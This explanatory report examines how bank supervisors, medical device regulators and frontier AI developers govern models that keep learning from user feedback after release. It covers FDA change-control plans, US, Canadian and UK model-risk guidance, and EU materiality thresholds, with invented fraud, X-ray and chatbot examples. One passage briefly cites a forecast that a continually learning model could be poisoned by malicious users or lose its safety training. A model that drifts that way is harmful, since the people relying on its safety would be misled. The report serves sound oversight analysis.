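# Governing deployed models that keep learning from human feedback: bank supervision, medical device regulation and frontier AI

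## What it means for a deployed model to learn from human feedback

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called parameters or weights, that training fits to data. Many models keep the same weights after release, but others change because their makers keep training them on users' ratings, corrections and recorded decisions.

Two kinds of public authority have experience with models in use. Bank supervisors examine model risk management, which is how banks test and monitor the models behind their decisions. Medical device regulators decide whether software that helps diagnose or treat disease can be sold, and which later changes need their approval. Developers of frontier systems, which are products built on the most capable general-purpose AI models, face a similar problem when they train on signals from their users.

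### From locked models to continual learning

Much of the vocabulary comes from medical device regulation. In April 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for comments on how it should regulate software that keeps learning after sale. Its *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* distinguished "locked" algorithms from "adaptive" ones. A locked algorithm does not change with use and always returns the same result for the same input. An adaptive algorithm changes through a defined learning process, so the same scan could produce different results in March and June. The machine-learning products that the FDA had authorised by then were typically locked, and the agency acknowledged that traditional device regulation was not designed for adaptive algorithms.

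The FDA's glossary of AI terms still describes a locked model as one that gives the same output for the same input and whose parameters or configuration cannot be updated. A definition that covers chatbots has to rely on the second condition, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently with identical weights. A locked model is therefore one whose parameters stay fixed after release until someone deliberately replaces the model.

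Continual learning is at the other end of the scale, where the model updates from incoming data while in use, often with no human decision before each update takes effect. Periodic retraining falls in between. The maker trains a new version on newer data at intervals and can test it before release.

The scale orders deployed models by who decides whether an update takes effect. With a locked model, a person decides on every replacement. With periodic retraining, a person may sign off each version or may have written a test that releases any version that passes. With continual learning, people design the learning process and set its limits in advance, and the software then applies those decisions to each update.

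How often a model changes is a separate matter from who decides on each change. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in a new version in August 2025, covers plans that let a device maker carry out described changes without a new application. In the 2024 version, the FDA asks makers to state how often they expect updates and whether the software will apply each change automatically or only after a human step. The FDA regards a device that changes once a year or less as primarily locked. Judged by who decides, though, a yearly update that installs itself is less locked than a weekly one that an engineer must approve. Frequency still matters in practice, because an engineer who has to approve a new version every morning probably won't check most of them closely.

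In 2019 the FDA split adaptation into two stages, learning and updating. In the learning stage, the algorithm learns how to change its behavior, for instance from new cases added to its training database. In the update stage, the new version goes into use. A manufacturer can therefore let the algorithm learn continuously but hold back each update until someone has tested it.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators align their thinking, would keep that gap even for models that adapt on their own. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft that is neither regulation nor guidance, calls it critical to verify the safety of updates before they take effect. It also mentions grouping updates into batches as a defence against unwanted access. Taken strictly, the call for verification allows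 an automated check but rules out a model that changes with every case before the change has been tested. Much of what people call continual learning would then become very frequent periodic retraining.

### Changes outside the weights, and changes in one place

A product can change substantially while its model stays locked. Products built on language models usually combine the model with a prompt (written instructions that accompany each request), a retrieval system that fetches documents for the model to use, and sometimes a memory of earlier conversations. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that answers questions inside a clinical research platform. A new prompt template, a reworked retrieval pipeline, a revised set of documents or a new model version from an outside supplier can each alter the assistant's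 answers without any change to the platform's code.

These outer layers can affect what a system can do as well as how it phrases things. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish capability gains that come from the base model from those that come from other sources, such as tools, prompts or extra computation. One of their examples is Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger. It became the first language-model agent to discover a zero-day, a software flaw previously unknown to those who could fix it. Testing the language model without these tools would have been a poor way to predict that the system could do this.

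Goemans and colleagues also explain that today's language models are largely static because training a model on new tasks tends to erode its skill at old ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. User ratings therefore affect a chatbot's weights mostly when developers train a later version.

Human feedback can be saved as text that the model reads later or used to train its weights. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she wants metric units. The product can save a note and insert it into her later conversations, and she can delete the note if she changes her mind. If the developer instead trains the model on her request together with a million others, the effect spreads through weights that serve everyone, and no single entry can be deleted to undo it. The developer can go back to an earlier version (a rollback), but that discards everything else the new version learned.

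The example also shows the difference between local and global updates. A global update changes every copy of a product in the same way, while a local update applies only at a single site or to a single user. The FDA wants makers to explain which local conditions justify a local update. The 2019 paper had already discussed devices that could adjust to a hospital's own patients or to one physician's preferences. Local updates are attractive because hospitals differ. But a maker with two hundred hospital customers may end up with two hundred models, each with its own history, and an average score across all of them could hide a bad failure at one.

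### What feedback measures and what it misses

The feedback that makers train on falls into five kinds.

Explicit ratings, such as stars or a thumbs-up, record whether a person liked an output when they rated it. They leave out everyone who did not rate and whatever the rater could not judge. The second omission is serious when people ask questions because they do not know the answer.

A correction carries more information because the person supplies the answer the model should have given. A radiologist who moves a model's marker to another part of an image indicates both that the model was wrong and where the finding is. But corrections cover only the errors that someone noticed and had time to fix, and the corrections themselves can be wrong.

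An override carries less information, because the system records that someone acted against the model's recommendation but not why. The person may have had information the model lacked, or may have followed a policy unrelated to accuracy. IMDRF lists under-reliance and dismissal among the risks of medical AI, so some overrides will simply reflect distrust.

Case decisions are conclusions that people record in their ordinary work, such as that a payment was fraud or that a patient needs treatment. They are easy to train on because they look like facts about the world. IMDRF warns that routine health records can reflect cost, affordability or a patient's preferences. A model trained on who received a treatment therefore learns partly who could pay for it.

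The last kind of feedback is behaviour, such as continued use, copying an answer or closing the window. It is plentiful and takes users no extra effort, but it is the hardest to interpret. A person who leaves after one reply may have given up or got what she came for.

Silence is a problem in all five, because a developer may count it as agreement when a user neither corrects nor overrides an output. IMDRF describes two reasons for caution, automation bias (the tendency to rely on an automated system over one's own judgement) and verification fatigue. It adds that such problems may develop over time and be missed in testing or early use. An acceptance logged in the second year can therefore mean something different from an identical entry logged in the first week.

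Feedback is still useful because it is often the only information about real use that arrives quickly and in volume. But it records how people responded, so checking whether the model was right requires a separate source. In medicine that source is the reference standard, which the FDA's glossary describes as the best available method for establishing the true state of whatever is being examined. For example, a radiologist's click to accept a model's flag is feedback, while a later CT scan that confirms or rules out the finding is much closer to a reference standard. People giving feedback have also usually seen the model's answer first, which can lead to feedback drift, a change in a model caused by training on feedback that its own earlier outputs influenced.

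### Three running cases

The following cases are invented, but each combines a type of feedback with a place on the scale of updating.

A bank's fraud model scores a million card payments a day and sends the two thousand most suspicious to analysts, who mark each one as fraud or legitimate. Every night the bank retrains the model on those decisions. If the new version passes an automatic test, it goes live before morning without human review. This is periodic retraining, frequent enough to border on continual learning. The feedback consists of the analysts' case decisions, which cover 0.2 per cent of payments. For the other 998,000, the bank has to wait for customers to complain, which can take weeks, so each night's retraining may run before those complaints arrive.

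**The X-ray model.** Software examines chest X-rays as they arrive and moves those with a suspected collapsed lung to the top of the radiologists' list. The radiologists accept or correct each flag. Every few months the manufacturer retrains the model on these responses from all its hospitals, and an engineer approves the new version before all the hospitals receive it. This is ordinary periodic retraining with a global update. Accepting takes one click and correcting takes several, so the easiest response for a busy radiologist is also the one the manufacturer treats as confirmation that the model was right.

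A chatbot developer collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the public and uses them to train the next version of its general-purpose assistant. Someone at the company decides when to release that version. Users range from experts to children and ask about many unrelated subjects. One user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together and gives the clear, friendly reply a thumbs-up. Her rating reflects the reply's clarity and tone, because she had no way to tell whether it was correct.

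### Why approval of one version does not settle the next

Updates create a governance problem because whoever approves a model, whether a regulator, a bank's own reviewers or a developer's release team, relies on evidence about how one version performed. That evidence does not automatically apply to the updated version, so the people responsible must either test the new version or show that the old evidence still applies.

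An update that raises a model's overall score can still worsen performance that the approval relied on. Suppose the X-ray manufacturer tests its model on 1,000 scans showing a collapsed lung, 900 from standard machines and 100 from portable machines at the bedside. The approved version finds 810 of the standard cases and 90 of the portable ones, which is 90 per cent of each. The retrained version finds 860 and 60. The total has risen from 900 to 920, but the share of bedside cases missed has risen from 10 to 40 per cent.

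For chatbots, the worry extends to behaviour learned in earlier training. Goemans and colleagues argue that with continual learning, a previously safe model could drift into unsafe behaviour, either because malicious users feed it poisoned data or because it accidentally loses its safety training. They are forecasting the behaviour of systems that mostly do not exist yet. The mechanism they point to, catastrophic forgetting, has also kept language models static so far.

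How much evidence must be renewed depends on how much the model has changed. Re-running every test after each small update would make nightly retraining impossible, and for many updates it would be unnecessary. Oversight therefore requires a criterion for material change, meaning an update large enough to need fresh review.

A frozen model also decays, because its weights stay the same while the world changes. Under data drift the inputs change, as when a hospital buys new scanners or begins to serve an older population. Under concept drift the relation between inputs and correct outputs changes, as when criminals adopt a pattern of small purchases that used to be innocent. Zhou, summarising earlier studies of clinical prediction models, reports that drift can degrade performance significantly unless someone regularly recalibrates or revalidates the models. In a document on the risks of machine-learning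 devices, ISO, the international standards body, likewise accepts that a model can require retraining after a period of use. The evidence behind an approval applies to one version of a model under the conditions of its test, and locking the model fixes the version but not the conditions.

Models must decay at very different speeds in the three cases. Fraudsters deliberately change their methods, so a bank that froze its fraud model for a year would risk missing new kinds of fraud. Collapsed lungs look much as they always have, although the machines used to image them change.

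A decline in a model's performance is a reason to act, but training on user feedback is not necessarily the right action. If a new kind of fraud never reaches the analysts, retraining on their decisions every night will not help, because those decisions contain no trace of it. IMDRF describes cases in which monitoring finds a drop in performance and the appropriate response is to change the device's labelling or re-evaluate it, without updating the model.

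When a model's performance has decayed, a reviewer should compare a retrained version with the old version's current performance, not its score at approval. Suppose a model found 90 per cent of cases when it was approved and finds 84 per cent today, while a retrained version finds 87 per cent. A rule that rejects any version below the approved score would keep the worse model in service. The reviewer therefore needs to know how the old version performs on current cases whose correct answers do not come from the feedback used to train the new one.

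## What power bank supervisors and device regulators hold over a model

Device regulators control whether a product may go on sale. The manufacturer of the X-ray model must complete whatever review the law requires before selling it to hospitals. A bank can build, test and start using its fraud model without such permission. A supervisor may first look at the model months later, if ever, while examining how the bank manages its models.

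An examiner typically asks for the bank's list of models, reads its policy on testing them, then picks a few models and checks who reviewed them and how the bank handled the reviewers' objections. If she finds a weakness, she can record a supervisory criticism, a formal finding that the bank's management has to answer. For serious failings, the US agencies can issue binding orders and impose fines. Because she is judging the bank, a mediocre model can pass if the bank knows its limits and uses it cautiously. She can also criticize the bank over an accurate model when nobody there can explain why they trust it.

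Most of the checking therefore falls to the bank's own staff. US supervisors call this "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to stay objective and the standing to force a change. The person who can block a new version of the fraud model usually works for the same bank as its developers.

### The US guidance of April 2026

Three federal agencies supervise US banks: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Their main guidance on models was SR 11-7, a letter that the Federal Reserve and the OCC wrote in April 2011 and the FDIC adopted in 2017. On 17 April 2026, all three agencies replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as SR 26-2 (*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026)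 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13 (*Model Risk Management*, 2026).

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banking organisations with more than $30 billion in total assets. It can still apply to a smaller bank whose use of models is unusually extensive and complex, or one that has moved beyond traditional community banking. A $5 billion bank that lends nationwide through an app using machine-learned credit scores might well qualify. For most small banks, the agencies consider ordinary internal controls sufficient. The OCC had already moved in this direction in October 2025, when it told community banks that it would not give them negative feedback solely for how often or how thoroughly they validated their models, provided their choices were reasonable given their risks (OCC, 2025).

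In a large bank, how much oversight a model gets depends on its materiality. The agencies assess materiality by the model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much business depends on its output. A fraud model that scores a million payments a day would very likely be material. For an immaterial model, the bank may do little more than identify it and watch for conditions that would make it material.

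The 2026 definition of a model is also narrower than the 2011 one. In 2011 a model was a quantitative method that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. Now the method must be "complex" and apply statistical, economic or financial theories. The agencies expressly exclude simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and deterministic rules with no such theory behind them. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists the narrower definition among the key changes. The bank's trained fraud classifier still counts as a model, but a fixed rule that blocks every card payment above $5,000 from a new country probably does not.

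Footnote 3 excludes much more. The agencies leave generative AI, which produces content such as text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by taking its own actions, entirely outside the guidance. They say both are novel and changing quickly. The guidance still covers other machine-learning models.

This boundary depends on the technology a bank uses, regardless of the task. If the bank replaced its fraud classifier with a language model that read each payment record and wrote a verdict, the guidance would no longer apply, even if the payments, analysts and nightly retraining stayed the same. There is a case for the exclusion, since the agencies wrote the guidance for methods that produce numerical estimates, and some of its tests fit free text badly. But novelty is an odd reason to give banks less guidance. The agencies add that a bank's own risk management should determine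 the controls on any tool the guidance leaves out, so the bank stays responsible, but there is no agreed text against which to judge its work.

### What an examiner can still do

SR 11-7 was also guidance and never had the force of a statute. Many large banks still treated it almost as a rulebook, because examiners judged them against it. The agencies have now rejected that use. According to the Federal Reserve text, the guidance contains no enforceable standards and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism".

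A footnote preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from insufficient management of model risk. The agencies have long had statutory authority to order a bank to stop "unsafe or unsound" practices.

If an examiner finds that nobody independent has ever reviewed the automatic test that releases the fraud model each night, she cannot criticise the bank merely for departing from the guidance. She has to connect the gap to a broken law or an unsafe practice, which is difficult before anything has gone wrong. How difficult depends on the meaning of "unsafe or unsound", which the OCC and the FDIC proposed in October 2025 to tie to material harm to a bank's financial condition or a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. A model that wrongly froze thousands of customers' cards might not count as unsafe or unsound under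 that proposal.

The lighter approach has critics in Congress and among state attorneys general. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, because they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) describes federal agencies as having spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while the attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction.

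In April the OCC said that the agencies planned to issue, "in the near future", a request for information on model risk management, particularly banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Such a request asks the public for evidence and does not itself change any rule. In May the law firm Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) still described the request as a plan, and it is not clear that the agencies have issued it since. The delay matters more if banks use the excluded systems for bigger decisions. Goodwin quotes an OCC report in which the agency expected that banks might consider using more generative and agentic AI for "material financial decisions" and warned that methods for validating such systems were still evolving.

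### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

On 4 November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. In a footnote, the OCC explains that "super intelligence" refers to the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with their promise and advancing capabilities, and cites an executive order of autumn 2026. The term therefore covers even a limited customer-service chatbot. The OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems because Bulletin 2026-13 already deals with other models.

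The framework has sixteen components, ranging from permitted use to internal audit. Its central idea is that controls could tighten as the possible consequences of failure grow. The OCC suggests classifying a system by those consequences, the agency the bank has given it and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could present a greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. These criteria are better than the ones the agencies chose in April. Under SR 26-2, a purely deterministic version of that agent, with no statistical or economic theory behind its rules, would not count as a model.

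Several components of the OCC's framework apply directly to systems that change after release. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's account of all six groups of components, reports that some model risk management principles may be instructive for these systems. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its model risk management to how fast a system changes, how random its answers are and how much it relies on outside or continuously updated models. The OCC also ties monitoring to the rate of change, and it wants banks to consider rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. The rigour and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is.

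The data governance component covers both the data a bank feeds into a system and the new data that use creates, including prompts, outputs, logs and feedback. If the fraud bank switched to a language model, an examiner could therefore reasonably ask who controls the analysts' verdicts before they become training data.

The examiner would have little authority behind her questions. The framework creates no expectations for banks, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports. Nearly every recommendation contains "may" or "could". Only the OCC issued the framework, so it does not direct examiners from the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. Banks will probably still read it closely because it lists what an examiner is likely to raise, and Morrison Foerster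 presents it to clients as insight into what examiners will ask about.

Bank regulators had begun to raise AI in routine examinations by June, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). By October they were stepping up efforts to contain its risks, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, has published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. Since most US banks have far less than $30 billion in assets, the state guide may apply to many that the federal guidance mostly does not cover.

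US supervisors are thus paying more attention to AI in banks while claiming less power to insist on particular controls. This combination can last for a while, because a bank that depends on its supervisor's goodwill will often fix a problem once someone points it out, but a bank that disagrees is now in a much stronger position to refuse.

### Canada and the United Kingdom

*Guideline E-23* (2025), from Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), is wider in scope. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to every federally regulated financial institution, including insurers, trust companies and foreign bank branches, with no asset threshold. A small trust company is covered but can do less than a large bank, because OSFI asks for effort in proportion to an institution's size, complexity and risk.

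OSFI's definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods. It requires only that the model process input data "to generate results", and doesn't limit those results to numerical estimates. A language model that wrote verdicts on payments would seem to be covered, so switching to one, which takes a US bank's fraud system out of SR 26-2, would make no difference in Canada. OSFI also says that models with "dynamic self-learning" may become prevalent.

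The institution still decides whether to use a model. It gives each model a risk rating, which determines how closely reviewers examine the model, how often the institution monitors it and how senior its approver must be. An institution can exempt models of negligible risk from the full process if it approves and tracks the exemptions. OSFI describes all of these as expectations, which are softer than a statute but firmer than the US text, because OSFI has not promised to withhold criticism from institutions that fall short.

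The corresponding text in the United Kingdom is *SS1/23*, a 2023 supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. In August 2026 a notice in the PRA's online rulebook directed readers to the Bank's website for an updated version, so some details of the 2023 text may be out of date.

In that 2023 form, SS1/23 applied only to UK banks, building societies and large investment firms that had permission to calculate their capital with internal models. It covered all of these firms' models, including those unrelated to capital, and its definition of a model allowed for qualitative as well as numerical outputs. The PRA also expected each firm to make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework, which gives the PRA a single person to question when something goes wrong. A supervisory statement is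 not a binding rule, but a bank that ignores one may struggle to show that it meets the PRA's binding requirements on risk management.

### The models that bank supervisors approve in advance

Bank supervisors do decide whether banks may use one group of models, those that help set a bank's minimum capital. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors or other creditors lose anything. Regulators set the minimum as a share of the bank's assets, weighted by risk, and some banks may calculate parts of the risk weights with their own models. In the EU and the UK, a bank needs its supervisor's permission first. The European Central Bank decides for the largest banks in the euro area, and the PRA decides for British banks.

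Supervisors are cautious because a bank's own model can reduce the capital it must hold. With a minimum of 8 per cent, a bank that holds €100 million of loans at a risk weight of 100 per cent needs €8 million of capital. If its model predicts fewer defaults than the standard formula assumes, and the risk weight falls to 50 per cent, the bank needs only €4 million and can lend out or distribute the difference. Nobody loses if the model is right. But if it underestimates defaults, the bank may earn higher returns for years before a recession reveals the shortfall, which depositors, the deposit insurer or the taxpayer may then have to cover.

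To get permission to use its own credit risk model in calculating capital, a bank in the EU must show that it has already used broadly similar rating systems in its risk management for at least three years. The supervisor examines the model, can attach conditions and can later withdraw permission. Certain changes to the model need fresh approval. US capital rules have long included a comparable step for the largest banks. These rules do not apply to the fraud model, because its output is not used to calculate capital.

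### How devices reach the market

Regulators normally review medical devices before sale, but the depth of review varies widely. In the United States, the FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers can sell most devices in the lowest class without premarket review. Most devices in the middle class go through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. The new device must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. A device of low or moderate risk with nothing suitable to compare it to can take the De Novo route. Devices in the highest class generally need premarket approval, for which the maker must provide scientific evidence that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective.

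The X-ray model would probably go through 510(k), because software that moves suspected emergencies up a radiologist's list is already on the market. The FDA would compare it with an earlier product, and might never see a trial that measures whether patients do better. This review is less thorough than "approval" suggests, but it is still legally required, and a maker that ignores it risks seizure of its products or a court order to stop selling them.

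The European Union reaches a similar result without a central agency. Under its 2017 Medical Device Regulation, the maker carries out a conformity assessment, documenting that the device meets the law's requirements. For all but the lowest-risk devices, this work must be checked by a notified body, an organisation, often a private company, that national authorities designate and supervise. The notified body audits the maker's quality system, reviews its technical documents and issues a certificate. The maker can then apply the CE mark and sell the device across the EU. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally falls into a class that requires a notified body, and the more harm a wrong decision could cause, the higher the class.

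The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include any system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device already needs assessment by a notified body. The system's maker must meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. If the system continues to learn after sale, the maker must also reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.

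As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028 at the latest. In December 2025, as part of a revision of the device rules, it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. A maker should check the current consolidated text before planning around either date. The Act also affects banks, because it treats AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except when the AI is used to detect fraud.

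Under both systems of device regulation, whether a product counts as a device depends on its intended use, which the maker largely sets through its claims. The X-ray software is a device because its manufacturer sells it to help diagnose disease. A general-purpose assistant whose developer makes no medical claims for it will usually fall outside device regulation, even when a user asks it whether two medicines are safe together.

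### Who pays when the model is wrong

When the X-ray model misses a collapsed lung, the patient bears the harm. She did not choose the software and probably does not know it exists, and compensation cannot fully undo an injury. The hospital that bought the model cannot easily test it. These are strong reasons for a regulator to review the model before it is sold. A single review of the manufacturer's evidence also saves two hundred hospitals from each repeating the work.

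A bank often bears the first losses from its own models' errors. If its fraud model lets through a $500 payment on a stolen card and the bank reimburses the customer, the bank loses $500 and has a strong reason to improve the model. Financial losses are also easier to reverse than harm to health. And a large bank may run hundreds or thousands of models, many of them unique to it, so a supervisor who had to approve each one would either delay routine work or approve models without properly reviewing them.

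This defence is weaker for errors that the bank does not pay for. Suppose the model blocks a legitimate payment and the customer misses her rent. The bank may lose only a few dollars of call-centre time. If it tunes the model to minimise its own losses, it will block too many honest customers, and its accounts will not show the mistake. The Federal Reserve text defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, whereas SR 11-7 covered adverse consequences in general. OSFI also defines model risk by financial impact, although customer impact can enter its risk ratings. Consumer protection and anti-discrimination law cover some of the remaining harms, usually after the customer has suffered them.

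The rules for capital models suggest that outside scrutiny should depend on who bears the loss when a model is wrong, rather than on whether a bank or a hospital uses it. Supervisors require advance approval of capital models because the bank gains from an optimistic error and others may have to bear the loss. Device law similarly applies lighter rules to products that can do little damage. By the same reasoning, a model that decides who gets a mortgage or whose account to freeze deserves more outside scrutiny than one that forecasts demand for cash, even if both matter equally to the bank's profits. Advance approval may be too slow for a model that changes every night. But when others bear the loss, it is hard to justify letting the bank choose its own controls and promising not to criticise it for departing from the guidance.

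Bank supervisors have one advantage over device regulators, which is continuing access. Examiners return regularly and, at the largest banks, work there year-round, so they can ask about this month's version of a model. A device regulator can inspect factories and collect reports of injuries, but it has the most leverage before the first sale. Its power over a model that keeps learning therefore depends on which later versions the maker must resubmit for review.

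## When an update counts as a change to the model

While OSFI was consulting on its model risk guideline, Canadian financial institutions asked how they could approve each modification to a model, as OSFI expects, when the model is "always changing". In a letter accompanying the final guideline, OSFI replied that institutions should set internal criteria for deciding when a self-learning model has materially changed.

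The reply removes a contradiction between OSFI's guidance and nightly retraining. OSFI lists changes to a model's parameters in the guideline among the events that should prompt a review, and adds in the letter that approval should come before a change takes effect. Retraining nearly always changes parameters, so on a strict reading the bank in the fraud example would need a review every night. If only material changes need a review, the nightly retraining can continue.

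But OSFI gives no numerical threshold, and it does not specify what to measure or which earlier version to compare against. It asks institutions to define criteria for material modifications as part of their monitoring, and to have a process for handling models that reset their own parameters. A bank could do both with a criterion so loose that it never leads to a review. OSFI had some reason to leave the choice open, since the guideline covers everything from fraud detection to life insurance and no single threshold would suit them all. It also has some indirect influence over the choice, because a model's autonomy can raise its risk rating. Still, OSFI settled only whether every update needs approval, and institutions must decide the harder question of which ones do.

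The question is harder when an outside supplier updates the model. Institutions asked OSFI for a grace period to validate such updates after they went live, but OSFI declined. An institution may still adopt an exceptions policy that allows limited and specific uses before validation is complete.

A bank that writes its own criterion has to choose a quantity to measure, a limit, and an earlier version of the model to compare with. A poor choice of earlier version can make the limit useless.

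### Small updates that add up

Suppose the bank reviews its fraud model whenever the share of fraud the model misses has risen by one percentage point. The model missed 10 per cent of fraud at its last validation, and each nightly update raises that share by 0.1 points.

| Night | Fraud missed | Rise since previous night | Rise since validated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1% | 0.1 point | 0.1 point |
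| 9 | 10.9% | 0.1 point | 0.9 point |
| 10 | 11.0% | 0.1 point | 1.0 point |
| 30 | 13.0% | 0.1 point | 3.0 points |

Suppose a bank's fraud model misses 10 per cent of fraud at validation, and each nightly update raises that rate by 0.1 percentage point. The bank reviews the model if the rate rises by one point. It will do so after ten nights if it measures the rise from the last validated version, but never if it compares each version only with the previous night's. Without a review, the model will miss 13 per cent of fraud after 30 nights. If criminals attempt 1,000 fraudulent payments a day, 30 more will then succeed each day than at validation.

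Britain's PRA expects firms to manage the risk that small recalibrations accumulate into a material change that nobody has tested, as it explained in *PS6/23* (2023), its response to comments on the draft of SS1/23. The 2022 draft, *Model risk management principle for banks*, had a stricter rule requiring models with dynamic calibration to recalculate their performance tests automatically at every calibration. Some firms objected that this would take too much computing and might be impractical for some models, such as those used in algorithmic trading. The PRA dropped the separate rule and addressed the concern in its general principle on model changes.

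The final version of SS1/23, the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks*, calls for firms to test material changes, including those that build up "over a period of time in dynamic models". The PRA uses "dynamic models" to mean models that can adapt, recalibrate or otherwise change autonomously in response to new inputs. The test is a parallel comparison of outputs from before and after the change against actual outcomes. An April 2026 amendment, set out in the PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026), changed one introductory paragraph of SS1/23 but not this principle.

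The principle rules out judging every update only against the previous one. But it does not set the length of the period, and the PRA leaves the criteria for materiality to each firm's own policies. In the fraud example, a bank that looked back one week would see a rise of 0.7 points and take no action. It could repeat this every week without the measured rise ever reaching the limit. Comparing the model with its last validated version avoids this problem because the period covered grows until someone reviews the model.

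Even that comparison can allow slow decline. Suppose the reviewers decide on the tenth night that 11 per cent is tolerable and validate the new version. The baseline is now 11 per cent, so the next review comes on the twentieth night at 12 per cent and another on the thirtieth at 13. Each of the three reviews accepts an increase of one percentage point, although the same reviewers might have refused three points at once. The bank can prevent this by adding a second limit, measured from the first version it approved. It should check both limits by running the old and new versions on the same recent payments.

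The example also assumes that the bank knows every night how much fraud it missed. If customers take three weeks to complain, the bank won't discover the breach on night 10 until around night 31, when the model is already missing 13.1 per cent of fraud. A one-point rise can also be hard to distinguish from chance. If a model's true miss rate is 10 per cent and the bank tests it on 1,000 known fraud cases, the standard error is about 0.95 point, so chance alone will often move the result by nearly a point. Testing both versions on the same cases usually reduces the noise, but a bank with few confirmed frauds may need to set a wider limit or wait longer.

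### Numerical thresholds for capital models

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sets numerical thresholds for material changes to one group of models, the credit models that help set a bank's minimum capital. The thresholds are based on risk-weighted exposure, meaning the bank's loans and other credit, weighted by risk.

A bank needs its supervisor's permission for a change that reduces risk-weighted exposure by at least 1.5 per cent across the banking group, or by at least 15 per cent within the portfolio the model covers. If a change doesn't need permission but reduces exposure within that portfolio by at least 5 per cent, the bank must notify the supervisor two months before making it. The bank can report most smaller changes afterwards, at least once a year. The regulation also lists changes that need permission or advance notice whatever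 their effect on exposure.

A bank might have €100 billion of risk-weighted exposure, including €20 billion from mortgages and €2 billion from loans to small businesses. If a new version of its mortgage model lowers the mortgage figure by 8 per cent, the bank's total falls by €1.6 billion, or 1.6 per cent, so the change needs permission. An 8 per cent cut in the small-business figure lowers the total by only €160 million and requires two months' notice. A 20 per cent cut in the small-business figure would need permission because it would exceed the 15 per cent limit for a single portfolio.

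The bank must calculate both figures for the same date and the same set of loans, so that changes in its lending do not affect the comparison. Only reductions in the capital requirement count towards these thresholds, so a change that raised it by a fifth would not reach any of them, however badly the new model ranked borrowers. This makes sense if the main worry is that banks will choose models that make them look safer than they are, but it would be a poor rule for a fraud model or a medical device, where errors in either direction can hurt people.

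The regulation also forbids a bank to split one material change into several smaller ones. *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014*, proposed in March 2026 by the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for EU banks, would clarify this ban. A bank would assess modifications of the same nature to one rating system as a single change, along with different modifications that it makes at the same time. It could split a change that takes more than a year to introduce if it notified the supervisor of the plan. Thirty nightly retrainings by the same method would seem to be modifications of the same nature, so a bank would have to assess them together against the thresholds.

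The EBA sent the draft to the Commission on 30 March, according to a letter in the Council of the European Union's *Banking Prudential (Basel III implementation)* (2026). The 2014 text applies until the Commission adopts a revision, but the 1.5, 5 and 15 per cent thresholds for model changes are the same in both texts.

The draft would also settle whether retraining on new data is a change at all. A recital of the 2014 regulation excludes the "on-going alignment" of models to the data used in calculations, and banks disagreed about what that covered. The EBA now treats feeding new loans into an existing model as ordinary use, and recalibrating the model as a change, even if the only reason is newer data. Banks would normally report a recalibration afterwards if it only added the latest year of observations, but would have to give notice in advance if it went further, for instance by adding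 older years.

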